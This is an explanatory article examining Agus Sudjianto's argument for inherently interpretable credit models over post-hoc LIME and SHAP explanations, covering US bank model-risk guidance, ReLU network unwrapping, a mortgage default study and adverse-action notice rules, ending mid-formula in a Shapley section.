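# Agus Sudjianto's case for inherently interpretable models over post-hoc explanations

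## Sudjianto's argument and the bank rules behind it

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, on what terms, and how much money to hold against losses. For a long time, most credit models were short formulas that an analyst could check line by line. Machine learning models find patterns in data with less guidance from the analyst and can pick up relationships that a short formula misses. Many of them are black boxes, which means they are too complex for a person to follow from inputs to prediction. A bank that wants to capture those relationships can use a black box and explain it afterwards with a separate method, or it can build an inherently interpretable model, whose structure shows how each input affects the prediction.

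Agus Sudjianto, a former head of model risk at Wells Fargo, argues that banks should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. His argument concerns tabular data, which is data arranged in rows and columns, such as a lender's records of its borrowers' income, debts and payment history.

### The terms, worked through on one applicant

Suppose a hypothetical lender's model predicts mortgage defaults from two facts: whether the applicant's credit score is low, and whether the loan is large relative to the value of the house. The model predicts a 2% risk of default for an applicant with neither problem, 6% for one with only a low score, and 5% for one with only a large loan.

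An additive model's output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, so an applicant with both a bad score and a large loan would get 2 + 4 + 3 = 9%. Such a model is easy to read because each input has its own number, or its own curve if it can take many values. But suppose borrowers with both problems default far more often than this sum predicts, and the lender's model puts them at 15%. The extra 6 points are an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Here, a large loan adds 3 points for an applicant with a good score and 9 points for one with a bad score. An additive model can include a few two-input terms of this kind and stay readable, since a small table or a heat map can display each of them.

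Real models have dozens of inputs, and lenders often build them with boosted trees. A single decision tree is easy to follow: it sorts applicants into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits and assigns a number to each final group. A boosted model adds up many such trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it; XGBoost is a common implementation. Several hundred trees added together can contain more interactions than a person could list or check.

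The usual remedy is post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to account for a model's behaviour after training. LIME, one of the two methods that dominate the discussion, fits a simple model around one prediction and reads off its coefficients. For the applicant at 15%, the nearest variations change either the score or the loan. A good score lowers the risk to 5%, and a smaller loan lowers it to 6%. A LIME fit that stays this close to the applicant therefore puts the effect of the score at 10 points and that of the loan at 9. For an applicant with both a good score and a smaller loan, the same fit gives a risk of minus 4%, while the lender's model gives 2%.

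SHAP divides one prediction among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value. The calculation starts from a reference case, here the applicant with neither problem, adds the problems one at a time in every possible order, and averages the results. If the low score comes first it adds 4 points and the large loan then adds 9. If the loan comes first it adds 3 and the score adds 10. The averages are 7 points for the score and 6 for the loan, which sum to exactly the 13 points between 2% and 15%. (With a single chosen reference point, as here, the method is called baseline Shapley; SHAP software usually averages over many applicants instead.)

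The two methods therefore give different figures for the same applicant and model, and neither pair shows that 6 of the 13 points come from the combination.

The usual measure of accuracy in credit scoring is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### From engines to model risk

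In GDS Link's *Agus Sudjianto Discusses Democratizing AI, Interpretable Machine Learning, and Lessons from Crises*, an interview for the podcast The Lending Link released on 23 September 2024, Sudjianto recalled finishing a doctorate in machine learning in the 1990s, when the field offered no jobs, and going to Ford to design V6 and V8 engines. Bank of America recruited him around the start of 2004 to improve its processes, though he told the bank he knew nothing about banking. He later headed quantitative risk there, moved to Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, and then ran model risk at Wells Fargo. Model risk management is a bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring its models, so for years his job was to find faults in models before the bank relied on them.

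At Wells Fargo he and a small team wrote PiML (Python Interpretable Machine Learning), a free toolbox for building and testing interpretable models. They built it in about five months for a conference workshop and released it in May 2022. By his count, it had been downloaded more than 300,000 times by the time of the interview. The software company H2O.ai then hired him as a senior vice president to develop products for evaluating generative AI, and announced the hire in June 2024 in *H2O.ai Taps Agus Sudjianto to Make GenAI Trustworthy*. He is also a senior adviser to Solytics Partners, which markets MoDeVa, his successor to PiML, in *Unlock Speed, Scale, and Depth in AI/ML Analytics*.

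He has built tools of the kind he recommends, and companies he works with sell them. The fullest written version of his case, *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021), is similarly limited because it draws largely on four of their own earlier papers. Both worked in Wells Fargo's model risk group at the time, and they state in a footnote that the views are their own and not necessarily the bank's.

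### What supervisors expect of a bank's models

Sudjianto's argument suits banks because US supervisors have expected them to justify their models since 2011. In April of that year the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) lists conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as the guidance's three core elements of validation. A bank can carry out outcomes analysis on even an opaque model, because it only has to compare predictions with what happened. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess because it means that a model's design and behaviour make sense for its purpose, and nobody can judge that without knowing what the model does with its inputs. In lending, Sudjianto and Zhang say, the effect of each input should agree with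 what the business knows, so a worse credit score should go with a higher probability of default.

The OCC became more explicit in August 2021, in a handbook on model risk management for its examiners. It told them to check whether a bank's risk ratings for its AI models took explainability into account, and called transparency and explainability "key considerations" in managing complex models. Sudjianto and Zhang quoted both passages a few months later to support their position.

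On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the handbook along with the 2011 text. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is explicitly not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor model management.

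Conceptual soundness is still part of validation under SR 26-2, but the agencies now give banks more freedom in how they show it. Where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as possible alternatives. Benchmarking doesn't require an explanation of the model. The guidance doesn't use the word "explainability", and it doesn't define an interpretability measure, so a bank could presumably submit a SHAP report as readily as an additive model.

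In November the OCC (2026) added a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", its new name for artificial intelligence. The framework is aimed mostly at generative AI and agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, and it leaves ordinary credit models under the April guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of nine factors that a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of a use, and the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

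Supervisory guidance therefore supports Sudjianto's position less in December 2026 than it did when he and Zhang wrote. US law separately entitles applicants to reasons when a lender refuses credit or changes its terms unfavourably (an "adverse action"), and the April guidance does not change that right.

### Four premises

Sudjianto's argument, as it runs through the 2021 paper and the 2024 interview, rests on four premises:

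1. A lender must be able to show that its model is sound and to give reasons for its decisions.
2. Post-hoc explanations are approximations, and they can be wrong.
3. Developers can constrain flexible models until people can read them.
4. The constraints cost little accuracy.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If post-hoc explanations were dependable, a bank could meet its duties with a black box and a SHAP report, and it would have no reason to constrain the model. If the constraints made the model much less accurate, the bank would have to weigh readability against making more bad loans and turning away more creditworthy people.

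Sudjianto does not base the lender's duties on regulation alone. A credit decision shapes the applicant's economic future, he told GDS Link, and the bank then has to carry the loan through good years and bad. A lender that cannot tell why its model approves people cannot easily judge whether those reasons will hold in a recession. This part of his argument still applies after the 2026 change in guidance.

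In the interview, Sudjianto called post-hoc methods unreliable because they are approximations. The 2021 paper makes a slightly more careful claim, that LIME and SHAP "provide approximate explanations, but have many potential pitfalls", and that no single explanation method works for every model. Neither source gives enough support for the step from "approximate" to "unreliable". In the invented example above, the Shapley figures add up exactly but still leave something out, and whether the omission matters depends on the use. The figures may be enough for a declined applicant who wants to know what to fix, because they show that both the score and the loan size counted, but they are not enough for a validator who wants to know whether the model treats the combination sensibly. Researchers have documented cases in which LIME and SHAP fail outright, and the premise that these methods are unreliable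 depends on how often such failures affect real lending decisions.

Sudjianto has done most of his own work on the claim about constraints, which is an engineering claim. He and Zhang advise developers to start with a powerful model, such as a neural network, and then restrict its form. The developer can limit the number of inputs, keep each effect smooth, allow interactions between two inputs only, or require that an effect run in one direction, so that a better credit score never raises the predicted risk. Boosted trees can be constrained in the same way. If a developer allows each tree a single split, every tree uses one input, and the sum of several hundred trees reduces to one curve per input. Whether the resulting model is readable is partly a matter of judgement. Sudjianto and Zhang concede in their 2021 paper that interpretability is "a loosely defined concept" with no common quantitative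 measure, and they offer a qualitative rating template instead.

On accuracy, the paper mostly reports earlier results, including a finding that one of the authors' constrained networks was competitive with standard machine learning models. In the interview, Sudjianto compared interpretable machine learning models with traditional credit models. The traditional models typically contain no interactions, so a bank that replaces one with an interpretable machine learning model can gain predictive power and still understand how the model works. This is a weaker claim than saying that interpretable models match unconstrained black boxes, and a bank that already uses simple formulas can accept it without deciding whether they do.

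### What Rudin had argued, and what Sudjianto added

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already published the general form of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so an explanation simple enough to be useful must differ from the model in some cases. If the explanation is right for 90% of cases, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the user has to trust two models instead of one. Rudin also denied that interpretability must reduce accuracy when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful.

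Rudin still argues for interpretable models. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, reported a keynote in April in which Rudin described early work on New York City's power grid. The black-box models used to recommend manholes for repair looked accurate, but engineers could not make sense of the recommendations or troubleshoot the models. When the team switched to interpretable models, the engineers could spot mistakes, and accuracy improved. This is one project, recounted by someone who worked on it, but it suggests that interpretable models might end up more accurate in use because people can see and correct their errors.

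Sudjianto shares Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations and her optimism about the accuracy of interpretable models. His own contribution is to adapt the argument to banking by tying readability to conceptual soundness, which bank validators already had to assess. Rudin argued from the stakes of the decision. Her example models are often very small, such as short lists of rules or scorecards that a person can add up by hand, while Sudjianto starts with neural networks and other flexible models and restricts them. The resulting models can capture more of the data but are harder to read.

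Besides readability, he asks for testing, an approach he traces to Ford. He told GDS Link that an engine has to start in a Minnesota winter and run in Death Valley, and that a model likewise needs "test to failure". The validator looks for the conditions in which the model breaks, finds the cause, and then fixes the model or manages the risk. The abstract of his 2024 keynote, available from Loyola University Chicago, lists noisy inputs, corrupted data and conditions unlike those of the training data among the things to test. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) likewise describes validation as checking a model's soundness and outcomes and continuing to monitor it. A validator could have read every curve in a bank's model without learning how it would perform when unemployment shot up in the COVID-19 pandemic, because none of the model's data contained such conditions.

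### "Solved" for tables, open for language

Sudjianto made his strongest public claim in the September 2024 interview, when he said that interpretability for tabular data "in my opinion is solved" and that lenders no longer have an excuse for opaque models. He said models built with PiML are as explainable as logistic regression, the standard formula in credit scoring. This goes further than his 2021 assessment with Zhang, in which they rated their constrained networks somewhat below linear models for readability.

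His later work does not retreat from the claim, but it makes more room for post-hoc tools. MoDeVa provides exact interpretations of models that users build in it, and also offers LIME and SHAP. Solytics Partners advertises it for checking vendors' models too, including ones whose inner workings the bank cannot see. A validator who receives a model from outside may have nothing better than a post-hoc method, so offering these tools is compatible with Sudjianto's advice to people who build their own models.

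He has never extended the claim to language or vision models, which he called "still a challenge" in the same interview. For generative AI, he has emphasized testing. In March 2025, he promoted H2O.ai's validation tools in *H2O.ai Becomes First to Bring Model Risk Management to Generative AI*, and the company said it had trained staff at banks including Wells Fargo, Barclays and HSBC to test and monitor such models.

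## A readable neural network for mortgage default

Sudjianto's premise is that developers can constrain flexible models until people can read them, and the 2021 paper is its fullest demonstration. In it, Sudjianto and Zhang describe a design method, rate several models against it, and then work through a neural network that predicts mortgage default. A neural network is a demanding choice because it is the standard example of a black box.

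### The design method and its star ratings

Besides restricting a flexible model, the developer chooses inputs that mean something to a lender. The constraints in the paper's template include:

- Additivity: the model sums separate effects.
- Sparsity: it uses few inputs and few effects.
- Linearity: each effect is a straight line.
- Smoothness: the effects have no sudden jumps.
- Monotonicity: an effect runs in one direction where experts expect it to.
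- Few segments: a model that treats groups of borrowers differently has only a few groups.

For each constraint, a model earns four stars if it satisfies the constraint automatically, three if a developer can easily impose it, two if a developer can impose it roughly, and one if the model cannot satisfy it. Sudjianto and Zhang then give two overall ratings, one for local interpretability (the prediction for one borrower and close neighbours) and one for global interpretability (the model's behaviour across the whole dataset). They state no formula for combining the stars into these ratings.

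| Model | Local stars | Global stars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model (including logistic regression) | 4 | 4 |
| GAMI-Net (additive network with two-input terms) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Single decision tree | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sparse ReLU network | 4 | 2.5 |

The ReLU network, the type used in the mortgage study, loses stars for global interpretability because it applies different equations to different borrowers. A plain additive model gets the same scores as GAMI-Net, 3.5 and 3.5, so on this scale GAMI-Net's two-input terms don't make it less readable.

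### GAMI-Net

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, built an additive model out of many small neural networks. Its formula is:

g(E[y | x]) = μ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

For a default model, E[y | x] is the probability of default given the borrower's data, and g converts it to log-odds. On that scale, the model adds the effects to the constant μ. Each h is a small network that takes one input, so an analyst can plot it as a curve, while each f takes two inputs and can be plotted as a heat map.

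Three constraints keep the sum readable. Sparsity removes effects that barely improve predictions on data held back from training. Heredity allows a joint term for a pair of inputs only if at least one of them also has an effect of its own. Marginal clarity keeps a joint term from duplicating the separate effects of its two inputs.

The invented lender from the previous section shows why marginal clarity matters. The 15% risk of an applicant with both problems was the sum 2 + 4 + 3 + 6, with 6 points for the combination. An analyst could also start from 7%, the average of the lender's four risks (2%, 6%, 5% and 15%), and write the 15% as 7 + 3.5 + 3 + 1.5, where the combination adds only 1.5 points. Both sums describe the same model. GAMI-Net penalizes overlap between the joint term and the separate effects, so it produces the second version if the four kinds of applicant are equally common.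 This gives the reader a single breakdown, but the reader has to know the convention to interpret the 1.5 points correctly.

A GAMI-Net can still be large. On a dataset of hourly bike rentals, Yang and colleagues' model had nine single-input effects and 20 pairwise effects, so reading the whole model meant looking at 29 plots.

### How a ReLU network splits into linear equations

The mortgage network has a looser structure than GAMI-Net, and it is readable because its neurons use the ReLU function. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so for any borrower every neuron is either on or off. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, only multiplication and addition remain, and the network reduces to one linear equation. All borrowers with the same pattern share that equation and form a region.

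A network with two neurons is enough to show this:

f = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)

At the point (3, 1), both brackets are positive, so both neurons are on and f equals x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. At (2, 0.5), the second bracket is negative, so only the first neuron is on and f equals 2x₁ − 2x₂. The coefficient of x₁ is now 2 instead of 1. At (1, 3), only the second neuron is on and f equals 3 − x₁ − x₂, so raising x₁ lowers the output. If x₁ were a credit score, a validator would want to know about this reversal.

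*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) had already converted trained networks into equivalent sets of linear classifiers. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a toolkit called Aletheia, with plots and diagnostics for each region. For a network with two hidden layers, the coefficients in a region are the matrix product W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀. The W matrices hold the trained weights, and the D matrices have a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. In a default model, each region's equation gives log-odds, so each region has its own logistic regression.

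A network can have too many regions to interpret. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 neurons on home equity credit data from the scoring company FICO. The training set had about 7,900 records, and Aletheia extracted 7,423 equations from the network, almost one per record. About 98% of the regions held either a single record or only one outcome, and Sudjianto and colleagues accept that their method of interpretation does not apply to regions that small. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) likewise argue in *REALM* that, for ReLU networks in general, explanations this local are hard to compare from one case to the next.

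### The mortgage study

Sudjianto and Zhang used a much smaller network, with two hidden layers of five neurons each. Their data were 16,000 observations of home loans from 2004 to 2014. A loan could appear several times, so they kept all of its observations together when they split the data for training and testing. They balanced the sample at 8,000 defaults and 8,000 non-defaults, although defaults made up less than 1% of the original records.

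Aletheia found 62 regions, 14 of which contained a single observation or a single outcome. To remove the unreliable small regions, Sudjianto and Zhang merged neighbouring regions with similar equations, leaving three regions, and fitted a new logistic regression to each merged group.

| Typical borrower | Training observations | Share defaulting (balanced sample) | Most important inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
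| Middling score and loan-to-value ratio | 5,602 | 46% | Credit score and loan-to-value ratio |
| Low score, high loan-to-value ratio | 747 | 90% | Whether the borrower is already behind on payments |
| High score, low loan-to-value ratio | 219 | 15% | Whether the loan dates from before the financial crisis |

The default shares are high because of the balancing. If 1% of all loans defaulted, these shares would correspond to roughly 0.9%, 9% and 0.2%. A bank would have to make this correction before using the model's probabilities.

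The equations match what lenders know. The risk of default falls with credit score and rises with loan-to-value ratio. Loans made after the crisis performed better, which the paper attributes to stricter lending standards. The effect of time differs between groups. Among the weakest borrowers, those who have gone a long time without defaulting become less likely to default, while among the strongest borrowers the risk rises with time. A validator can compare each of these patterns with experience, as the test of conceptual soundness requires. However, the equation for the strongest borrowers is weakly supported because it is based on only about 32 defaults (15% of 219 observations).

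### How much the accuracy results support

According to the paper's table, merging raised the test AUC from 0.8316 to 0.8388, so the simpler model ranked borrowers slightly better. But the paper's text gives the original network's test AUC as 84.29%, and the 2020 Aletheia paper, which reports the same study, contains the same mismatch. If the text is correct, merging made the model slightly worse.

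Even by the table's figures, the gain is only 0.0072, measured on a single split of the data and reported without a margin of error. The two papers report the same regions and AUCs but describe the data differently. Sudjianto and colleagues describe a million records with 55 predictors, which they modified for confidentiality.

The lender may not have needed a neural network. Sudjianto and Zhang tested each region's equation on the whole training set, and the equation for middling borrowers had an AUC of 0.854 by itself, compared with 0.8532 for the three equations together. One logistic regression therefore ranked the training borrowers as well as the merged model did, but the comparison table omits ordinary logistic regression. On the FICO data, merging left a single logistic regression, and Sudjianto and colleagues concluded that a deep network was more complicated than the data required.

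These results are encouraging for a bank that wants a simple model. They are weaker evidence that developers can make a flexible model readable, because the flexibility was adding little here. Simplification reduces performance more when the pattern is curved. On an artificial dataset where the two outcomes form concentric circles, Sudjianto and colleagues found that merging lowered the average AUC from 0.917 to 0.872, even with about nine regions left.

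The mortgage table also leaves out boosted trees. For comparison with other models, Sudjianto and Zhang refer to *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (Chen, Vaughan and colleagues, 2020), which Sudjianto co-wrote. In that study, XGBoost had the best AUC on mortgage data, at 0.8522, and an ordinary neural network had 0.8461. The study used a million loans without balancing them, so its figures do not establish how boosted trees would have done on the 2021 sample.

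### Whether unwrapping is itself a post-hoc explanation

Sudjianto objects to explaining models after training, yet Aletheia is a separate program that analysts run on a trained network. The usual definitions do not settle whether Aletheia is post-hoc. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes post-hoc methods as ones developed independently of a model's architecture, and says a method is probably intrinsic if it works on only one specific model. Aletheia depends on the ReLU architecture, which supports Sudjianto's position. But the paper also classes input gradients as post-hoc. These gradients measure how the output responds to a small change in each input, and inside a region they are exactly Aletheia's coefficients (on the log-odds scale).

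Sudjianto's better reply is that the equations are exact. They give the same prediction as the network for every borrower in the region, which a LIME fit may not. Sudjianto and Zhang still described ReLU networks in 2024 as offering "exact local interpretability". According to *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023), the equations also give exact SHAP values, which software normally estimates, when all the comparison cases lie in the same region.

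The reply is sound for unwrapping, but only within a region. In the two-neuron example, the equation at (2, 0.5) implies that raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to the output. The true increase is 1.5, because the second neuron switches on along the way. A borrower who asked what a much better credit score would do could likewise get a wrong answer, even though the equation is exact in the borrower's current region.

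Merging is different because it fits new regressions, which no longer reproduce the network's predictions exactly. The three equations only approximate the original network, so Sudjianto's objection to post-hoc methods applies when they are used to explain it. If the bank uses the merged model to make its decisions, the equations are exact because they produce the predictions.

Part of the merged model is still hard to read, because it uses the original network to assign each borrower to a region before looking up the region's equation. A borrower could see the equation without learning why it applied. Cheng and colleagues address a similar problem in their own method by training a second model to explain the assignment, which reintroduces a post-hoc element. Sudjianto and Zhang offer an alternative, a retrained network with one layer of three neurons, which a lender could use without keeping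 the original. Its test AUC was 0.8368, almost the same as the merged model's.

### Whether people can read these models

Sudjianto and Zhang assigned the stars themselves and did not test whether anyone could read the models. Readability also has several meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes between models that a person can work through as a whole, models whose parts a person can examine one at a time, and models whose mathematics is merely open to inspection. The 62-region network easily meets the last standard and meets the second within each region, but hardly anyone could hold all 62 equations in mind.

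Even logistic regression, the model with four stars in both columns, can mislead readers. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coefficient of 1.61, which multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by five for each one-unit increase in the input. With that same coefficient, a one-unit increase takes a person at 10% risk to about 36% and a person at 25% risk to 62.5%, a much larger rise.

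They then tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan on small models with two inputs. Each participant saw the coefficients of a logistic regression and of a straight-line approximation to it, without knowing which was which, and had to predict how a change in one input would affect the output. Participants predicted the direction of the change about equally well for both versions, because the sign of the coefficient shows it. They mostly predicted the size of the change correctly for the straight-line version, but their most common answer for the logistic regression was "don't know". The difference in success rates was between 23 and 50 percentage points.

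This matters for the mortgage study because its three equations are logistic regressions. A validator can probably confirm from the coefficients that a better score lowers the risk, but would find it much harder to judge whether an effect is too large. The approximation that Dervovic and colleagues propose as a remedy does not suit mortgages well because it turns any risk below about 7% into zero. Fewer than 1% of the loans default, so most borrowers would receive a risk of zero.

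*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a test of the kind of model that GAMI-Net belongs to, in which 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bike rentals. They got 34% right with a curve and heat maps, and 54% with a rival design that draws separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert did no better with the heat maps, scoring 31% on them and 65% on the separate curves. The researchers were testing their own design and did not balance the order in which people saw the two formats, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the 34% score is hard to reconcile with a rating scale that does not penalize two-input terms.

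An exact explanation also does not guarantee understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that more correct explanations did not necessarily help people predict an AI's decisions. The experiment used artificial time series and simulated explanations, a setting quite different from a validator reading a credit model. Still, the result suggests that Sudjianto needs evidence that readers understand the equations, as well as a proof that the equations match the network.

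## Giving reasons to a declined credit applicant

A lender that refuses credit has to tell the applicant why. A lender that uses a black-box model can do this only if a separate method finds the right reasons, so the duty is a direct test of Sudjianto's premise that post-hoc explanations are unreliable.

### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is one of two federal statutes that govern adverse actions. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender denies credit, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't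 leave out a principal reason. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

When a credit report contributed to the denial, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. According to a Federal Reserve summary of the Act, the lender must also disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them). These factors explain the score and do not replace the reasons for the denial.

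In a 2022 circular on denials that involve complex algorithms, the CFPB told lenders to "validate the accuracy" of approximate explanation methods but did not specify how, according to Blattner and Spiess's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026 (Cullen and Dykman, *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B*, 2026). The amendments concern disparate impact (neutral policies that disadvantage a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The duty to give accurate reasons therefore appears intact, but lenders have less official guidance on whether a SHAP report satisfies it.

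The advocacy group Better Markets has criticized the OCC's November framework for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

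Regulation B's official interpretation also describes how a lender can choose its reasons. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's score with the average among applicants who barely passed, or among all applicants, and reports the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The comparison is simple for a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the joint effects among the factors.

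### Known faults of LIME and SHAP

Sudjianto cites three papers from 2020 on the weaknesses of these methods. LIME and SHAP both feed a model altered versions of a real record and measure how the output changes. Altered records often look unlike real ones, so a dishonest developer can train a model to recognize them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated when scoring real records but applied a harmless rule to altered ones, and the explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. A regulator who relied on a bank's explanations might be deceived this way, though a bank checking its own model would not be.

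Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, raised a difficulty that affects honest users too. A Shapley calculation has to "remove" inputs from a model that expects all of them, and there is no neutral way to do so. Drawing replacement values without regard to the other inputs can create impossible borrowers, such as someone with a balance of $8,000, a limit of $10,000 and only 20% of the limit in use. Drawing values that fit the rest of the record avoids this, but it can attribute part of the score to an input that the model ignores, merely because that input is correlated with one that the model uses.

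Molnar and colleagues listed mistakes that users make with post-hoc explanation tools, such as ignoring correlations between inputs and interpreting explanations as causal.

All three papers establish that the methods can fail. A lender also needs to know how often they fail on ordinary credit models.

### Tests on lending models

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, ran such a test with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. They trained several models on real credit bureau data, from a logistic regression to XGBoost and a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They drew 3,000 credit card applicants for whom XGBoost predicted a default risk above 10% and treated them as rejected. Five companies supplied four reasons for each rejection, and the research team added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

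Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess tested the answers indirectly. In one test, they looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the rejection, the model should accept few of these applicants. In the other test, they shifted the four inputs in the applicant's favour where possible and counted how many rejected applicants now passed, with a higher rate indicating better answers. They compared both results with those for four inputs picked at random.

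| Source of the four reasons | Complex models: lookalikes accepted | Complex models: passed after changes | Logistic regression: lookalikes accepted | Logistic regression: passed after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, LIME did little better than chance. SHAP did much better, but only when the user ranked the inputs by how much each raised the predicted risk. Some users ranked them by the size of the effect in either direction, which can list factors that helped the applicant as reasons for the denial. With that ranking, the model accepted 15% to 24% of the lookalikes. Two of the three LIME entries used the same ranking, so LIME itself is probably somewhat better than the table suggests.

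The tools also produced different reasons. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two well-ranked SHAP tools shared on average only 1.8 of their four reasons, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of this difference is superficial, because one tool may list 30-day delinquencies and another 60-day delinquencies. When Blattner and Spiess grouped the inputs into broader categories, the overlap between the SHAP tools rose to 2.3 of the four.

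In *Trust but Verify* (Gilson, 2022), Blattner described the team as "cautiously optimistic", provided the lender picks the right tool. The results support a narrower premise than Sudjianto's. LIME was unreliable on complex models, while a carefully chosen SHAP method usually found inputs that mattered. The study cannot establish whether his alternative is better, because Blattner and Spiess did not evaluate inherently interpretable models. They also lacked the names of some inputs, so they could not test the wording an applicant would receive.

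On complex models, even the four changes suggested by the best tool got only 15% of rejected applicants past the threshold. Jander, in *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?*, objects that SHAP and LIME do not show a declined entrepreneur what to change to win approval. The 15% figure fits that objection, but US law requires only the principal reasons. An interpretable model would not fully solve the problem either, because a borrower who pays off a card may then take out a personal loan, and the model's equation does not describe that response.

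Christoph Molnar, who led the 2020 catalogue of mistakes, still defends the use of flawed tools. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, he argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use a method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures. He argues that a scenario in which a tool misleads people does not show that it does more harm than good overall. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model. He also points out that SHAP recovers the coefficients of a linear model and the curves of an additive one.

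Molnar concedes that measuring the net benefit is hardly feasible, since it would take a representative sample of real uses. His evidence also comes from additive models, which people can already read, so it is of limited help to a lender with a black box. More importantly, he asks whether an imperfect explanation is better than none, whereas Sudjianto proposes replacing the model. Molnar's defence is strongest where a readable replacement would predict much worse.

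### Sudjianto's own Shapley method

Sudjianto himself has helped develop a post-hoc method for explaining adverse actions. He co-wrote *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) at Wells Fargo. He and his colleagues recommend baseline Shapley, which they call "model-agnostic", meaning it works on any model. They reject LIME for this purpose because a straight-line fit around the declined applicant may be inaccurate at the point where an applicant would be approved.

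The calculation is the same averaging over orders as in the invented mortgage lender's example, written as a general formula. Call the declined applicant D and the reference point, which the lender would approve, A. For a model with two inputs and a risk score f, there are two orders:

- Changing x₁ first assigns f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂) to x₁, and then f(A₁, D₂) − f(A₁, A₂) to x₂.
- Changing x₂ first assigns f(D₁, D₂) − f(D₁, A₂) to x₂, and then f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂) to x₁.

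Averaging the two orders gives the contribution of x₁:

E₁ = ½{[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

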